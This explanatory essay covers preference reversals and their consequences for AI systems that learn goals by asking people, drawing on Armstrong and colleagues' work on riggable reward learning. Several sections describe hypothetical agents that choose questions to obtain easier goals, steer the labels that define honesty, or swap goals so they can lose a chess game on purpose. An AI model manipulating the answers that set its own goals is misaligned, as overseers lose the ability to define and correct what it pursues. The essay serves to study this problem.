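In another of their experiments, 14 students played for real money and could revise their answers twice. Six reversed their preference at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The experimenters then tried to talk these 11 out of it, if necessary by explaining how someone could exploit them. Suppose a student values the long shot at $7.50 and the safe bet at $3.88. The student buys the long shot for $7.50, swaps it for the safe bet, which they like better, and sells that for $3.88. They have lost $3.62, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Nine of the 11 changed at least one answer, three of them only after hearing about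 this trick. The other two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

### Critics and replications

The finding troubled economists, whose theories assume that a preference doesn't depend on how someone measures it. David Grether and Charles Plott described their experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic writes in *The Construction of Preference* that they addressed 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted in their experiments. They also appeared in a Las Vegas casino, where 87 per cent of the people who chose the safe bet in one pair put a higher price on the long shot.

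Reversals faded in experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Slovic says two such studies eradicated them, but Collins and James (2015) describe the published results of one as a reduction. People rarely get that kind of practice before a system asks them about an unfamiliar case.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, asked each question several times to separate real reversals from random variation. Their 184 participants chose eight times between an 80 per cent chance of £12 and a 25 per cent chance of £50. They also chose repeatedly between each bet and different guaranteed sums, from which the researchers inferred the bet's value to them. Finally, they stated each bet's value directly, four times, by moving a slider.

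| How the researchers valued the bets | Chose the safe bet but valued the long shot more | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| From repeated choices | 12 people | 1 person |
| From directly stated values | 117 people | 1 person |

Eighty-five people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times. Valuing and choosing each gave fairly consistent results, but the two methods disagreed. A system that only asks for comparisons would therefore get consistent answers, with no sign that ratings would give a different result. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which method reveals a person's true preference.

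Not every effect of this kind has been replicated. An earlier experiment suggested that options with striking good and bad points attract more attention whether people are choosing an option or rejecting one. Other researchers repeated it with 1,026 people and found no consistent support. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, note that the replication reused the original descriptions of the options, though people's tastes may have changed in the meantime. The evidence for preference reversals is much stronger than the evidence for this effect.

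### Lives, money and clean air

The effect extends to questions about values. Slovic describes a study of two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programmes, 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their figures, only 4 per cent would have preferred the programme that saved more lives.

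In another study, 41 per cent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic suggests that few people have a stable price for clean air in mind, because it is complex and unfamiliar to value. He illustrates the alternatives with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the last umpire.

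That seems too strong for goals in general. The bets were almost equally valuable and both safety programmes had advantages, whereas people don't have to construct a preference for keeping their house from burning down. But a system that looks for conflicts between plausible goals will tend to find cases where each option has advantages, and the form of the question is likely to matter most in those cases.

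### A system that can predict the answers

Stuart Armstrong, whose measure of conflict between rewards can prompt a system to ask for help, saw that asking could be dangerous. Suppose a system could ask either of two questions whose answers would lead it to very different reward functions. If it can predict both answers, it is close to choosing its own reward function and getting people to approve the choice.

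The road safety study shows that this takes little deception. A planning system might be undecided between "save as many lives as possible" and "save lives cheaply". If it takes answers at face value, it can expect to learn the first goal by asking people to choose and the second by asking them to fill in a missing figure. Both questions are honest, but if saving lives cheaply is easier to achieve, a system optimizing for a high score will ask for the missing figure.

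Armstrong proposes giving the system example questions and answers, labeled as manipulative or honest. The system should then prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. It can refine how it classifies manipulation by suggesting more examples and asking people to label them, although it must do this without manipulating them.

Armstrong expects these remedies to stop working as the system becomes more capable. Eventually it could get any answer it wants by finding a question that passes as honest, and it could also steer the labels that define honesty. People would then have nothing left to teach it, because it would know how it could have obtained the opposite of any lesson they gave. The system would have to extend its goals by its own judgement, and he would add an extra layer of caution. This is more a fallback than a solution, and it makes the system's early training on honesty very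 important.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalized this worry in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while trying to score well on it. A *learning process* is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each possible history *h* of actions and observations.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world alone determine the right reward function, so that the agent's actions affect only what it finds out:

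P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, μ is one way the world might be (including what each person would say if asked), and the sum is over every possible μ.

The process is *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over everything it might observe, and *unriggable* otherwise. The planning system's process is riggable because its chance of learning to put lives first is 67 per cent if it asks one question and 4 per cent if it asks the other.

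In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal, with a reward of 10, against 1 for medicine. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point whichever goal is right:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
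| Score if banking is the right goal | 9 | 10 |
| Score if medicine is the right goal | 0 | 1 |
| Goal the child adopts | Banker | Doctor |
| Score by the adopted goal | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by a point under either goal, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. The child gives up a guaranteed point to acquire a goal that is easier to satisfy. Any system that treats such answers as discoveries would do the same if it followed the value-of-information formula.

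If the child instead knows that its parents agree, but not which answer they would give, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent will give the same answer. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker". But the child can still influence the result, because when the parents disagree, its goal depends on which one it asks.

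Armstrong and colleagues prove three main results:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and an agent with an unriggable process never picks a plan that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate goal.
- For every riggable process, there is some relabelling of its reward functions that would make the agent pick such a plan.
- Every unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough.

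The last result offers limited reassurance, because the equivalent uninfluenceable process can have reward functions that nobody intended. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent should want White or Black to win a game of chess, and the agent plays that side. Before the toss, it can swap which goal each outcome assigns without changing which side it will play. Each goal remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it can then achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

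The theorems also assume that the agent knows all the relevant probabilities and acts for a fixed number of steps. They concern agents that learn and pursue a goal at the same time. A system that finishes asking questions before it starts optimising has less reason to steer the answers, though their form can still mislead it.

### Fixing the question in advance

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable if the goal depends on what would have happened under a default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that people would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

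They tested this in a small grid world with the two parents, a pile of money worth 10 and a stethoscope worth 1. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The ordinary agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it reached first, and split its goal evenly between the two careers if it asked neither.

| What the agent knows about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Its true score | Score with the default policy |
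|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent avoids a question because it knows the answer. Until it asks, it can count half the money's value towards its score.

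The remedy takes a lot of work beforehand, because someone has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward because people are kept involved in large part so that they can correct the system later.

A default policy also doesn't stop the form of the question from influencing the answer. If the designers of the planning system make it ask for a straight choice by default, it can't switch to asking people to fill in a missing figure. But the designers have then largely decided that lives come first, perhaps without realising it.

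### Concepts and groups without a settled answer

Some terms have no single correct reading. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) discuss words such as "fairness" and "democracy", whose meaning rival groups contest, and "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. They call it *ambiguity collapse* when a language model gives such a term one meaning and bypasses the debate through which people would normally settle it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book.

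People and institutions also settle what ambiguous terms mean, often for good reason. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models differ because they apply their interpretations on a huge scale, users tend to take the output as final, and there is usually no identifiable author to challenge and no way to appeal. Their paper describes possible harms but doesn't measure how often they occur.

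One of those harms resembles the construction of preferences. Before rankings of American law schools became dominant, applicants often worked out what they wanted from a legal education by reading about schools and visiting them. Rankings let them skip that work. A quick clarifying question could do the same if it offers two interpretations to someone who needed time to think of a third.

A question can also do harm by forcing a group to be precise. Policymakers with different aims can sometimes support the same programme as long as nobody makes them rank those aims. A machine learning system that needs a single explicit objective may break up their coalition. A system might also ask one user what "hate speech" means before it moderates a whole platform, but that user has no more right than the model to decide for everyone.

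Even when everybody in a group has a firm preference, the group may not. Suppose a household robot has one free hour:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Weed | Cook | Clean |
| Father | Cook | Clean | Weed |
| Daughter | Clean | Weed | Cook |

Two of the three prefer weeding to cooking, two prefer cooking to cleaning, and two prefer cleaning to weeding. If the robot holds a vote between two jobs and then another between the winner and the remaining job, it can make any job win by choosing which two go first. For example, starting with weeding against cooking leads to cleaning, while starting with cooking against cleaning leads to weeding. This happens even though everyone votes honestly and consistently. Voting theorists call it Condorcet's paradox, and asking more questions of the same kind won't resolve it.

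### Acting when the answer depends on the question

Asking again in another form is a good way to detect the problem. If someone chooses the safe bet but then puts a higher price on the long shot, the system should not rely on either answer alone. It could show the person the conflict and let them think it over, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did. But their interviewers pressed quite hard, which may have influenced the revised answers. The extra question also takes time, so this method best suits high-stakes decisions.

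Asking several people can reveal disagreement, but it doesn't help when the form of the question pushes nearly everyone the same way. A majority vote among Loomes and Pogrebna's participants would have favoured the safe bet under one method and the long shot under another, and would have looked decisive both times.

The system can also keep several readings open. Armstrong accepts that some ambiguities will never go away, and suggests a cautious mixture of the possible goals. The grid-world agent that chose not to ask was using a simple average of the two goals, and its trip to get the money scored 4.9. If it had scored each plan by the worse of the two goals instead, the same trip would have scored −0.1, because it does nothing for a future doctor. But with scoring that cautious, almost any useful action looks bad under at least one reading.

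Acting only where the interpretations agree seems the best default when waiting does little harm. Planners would choose a road safety programme that saves more lives for less money however they asked the question. The school library could keep the books that are acceptable on every reasonable reading of the law and remove those that are acceptable on none. A committee that has to give its reasons and hear appeals would decide on the rest. This is slower than asking ChatGPT, and if the law sets a deadline, the committee may still have to pick a reading that many parents reject.
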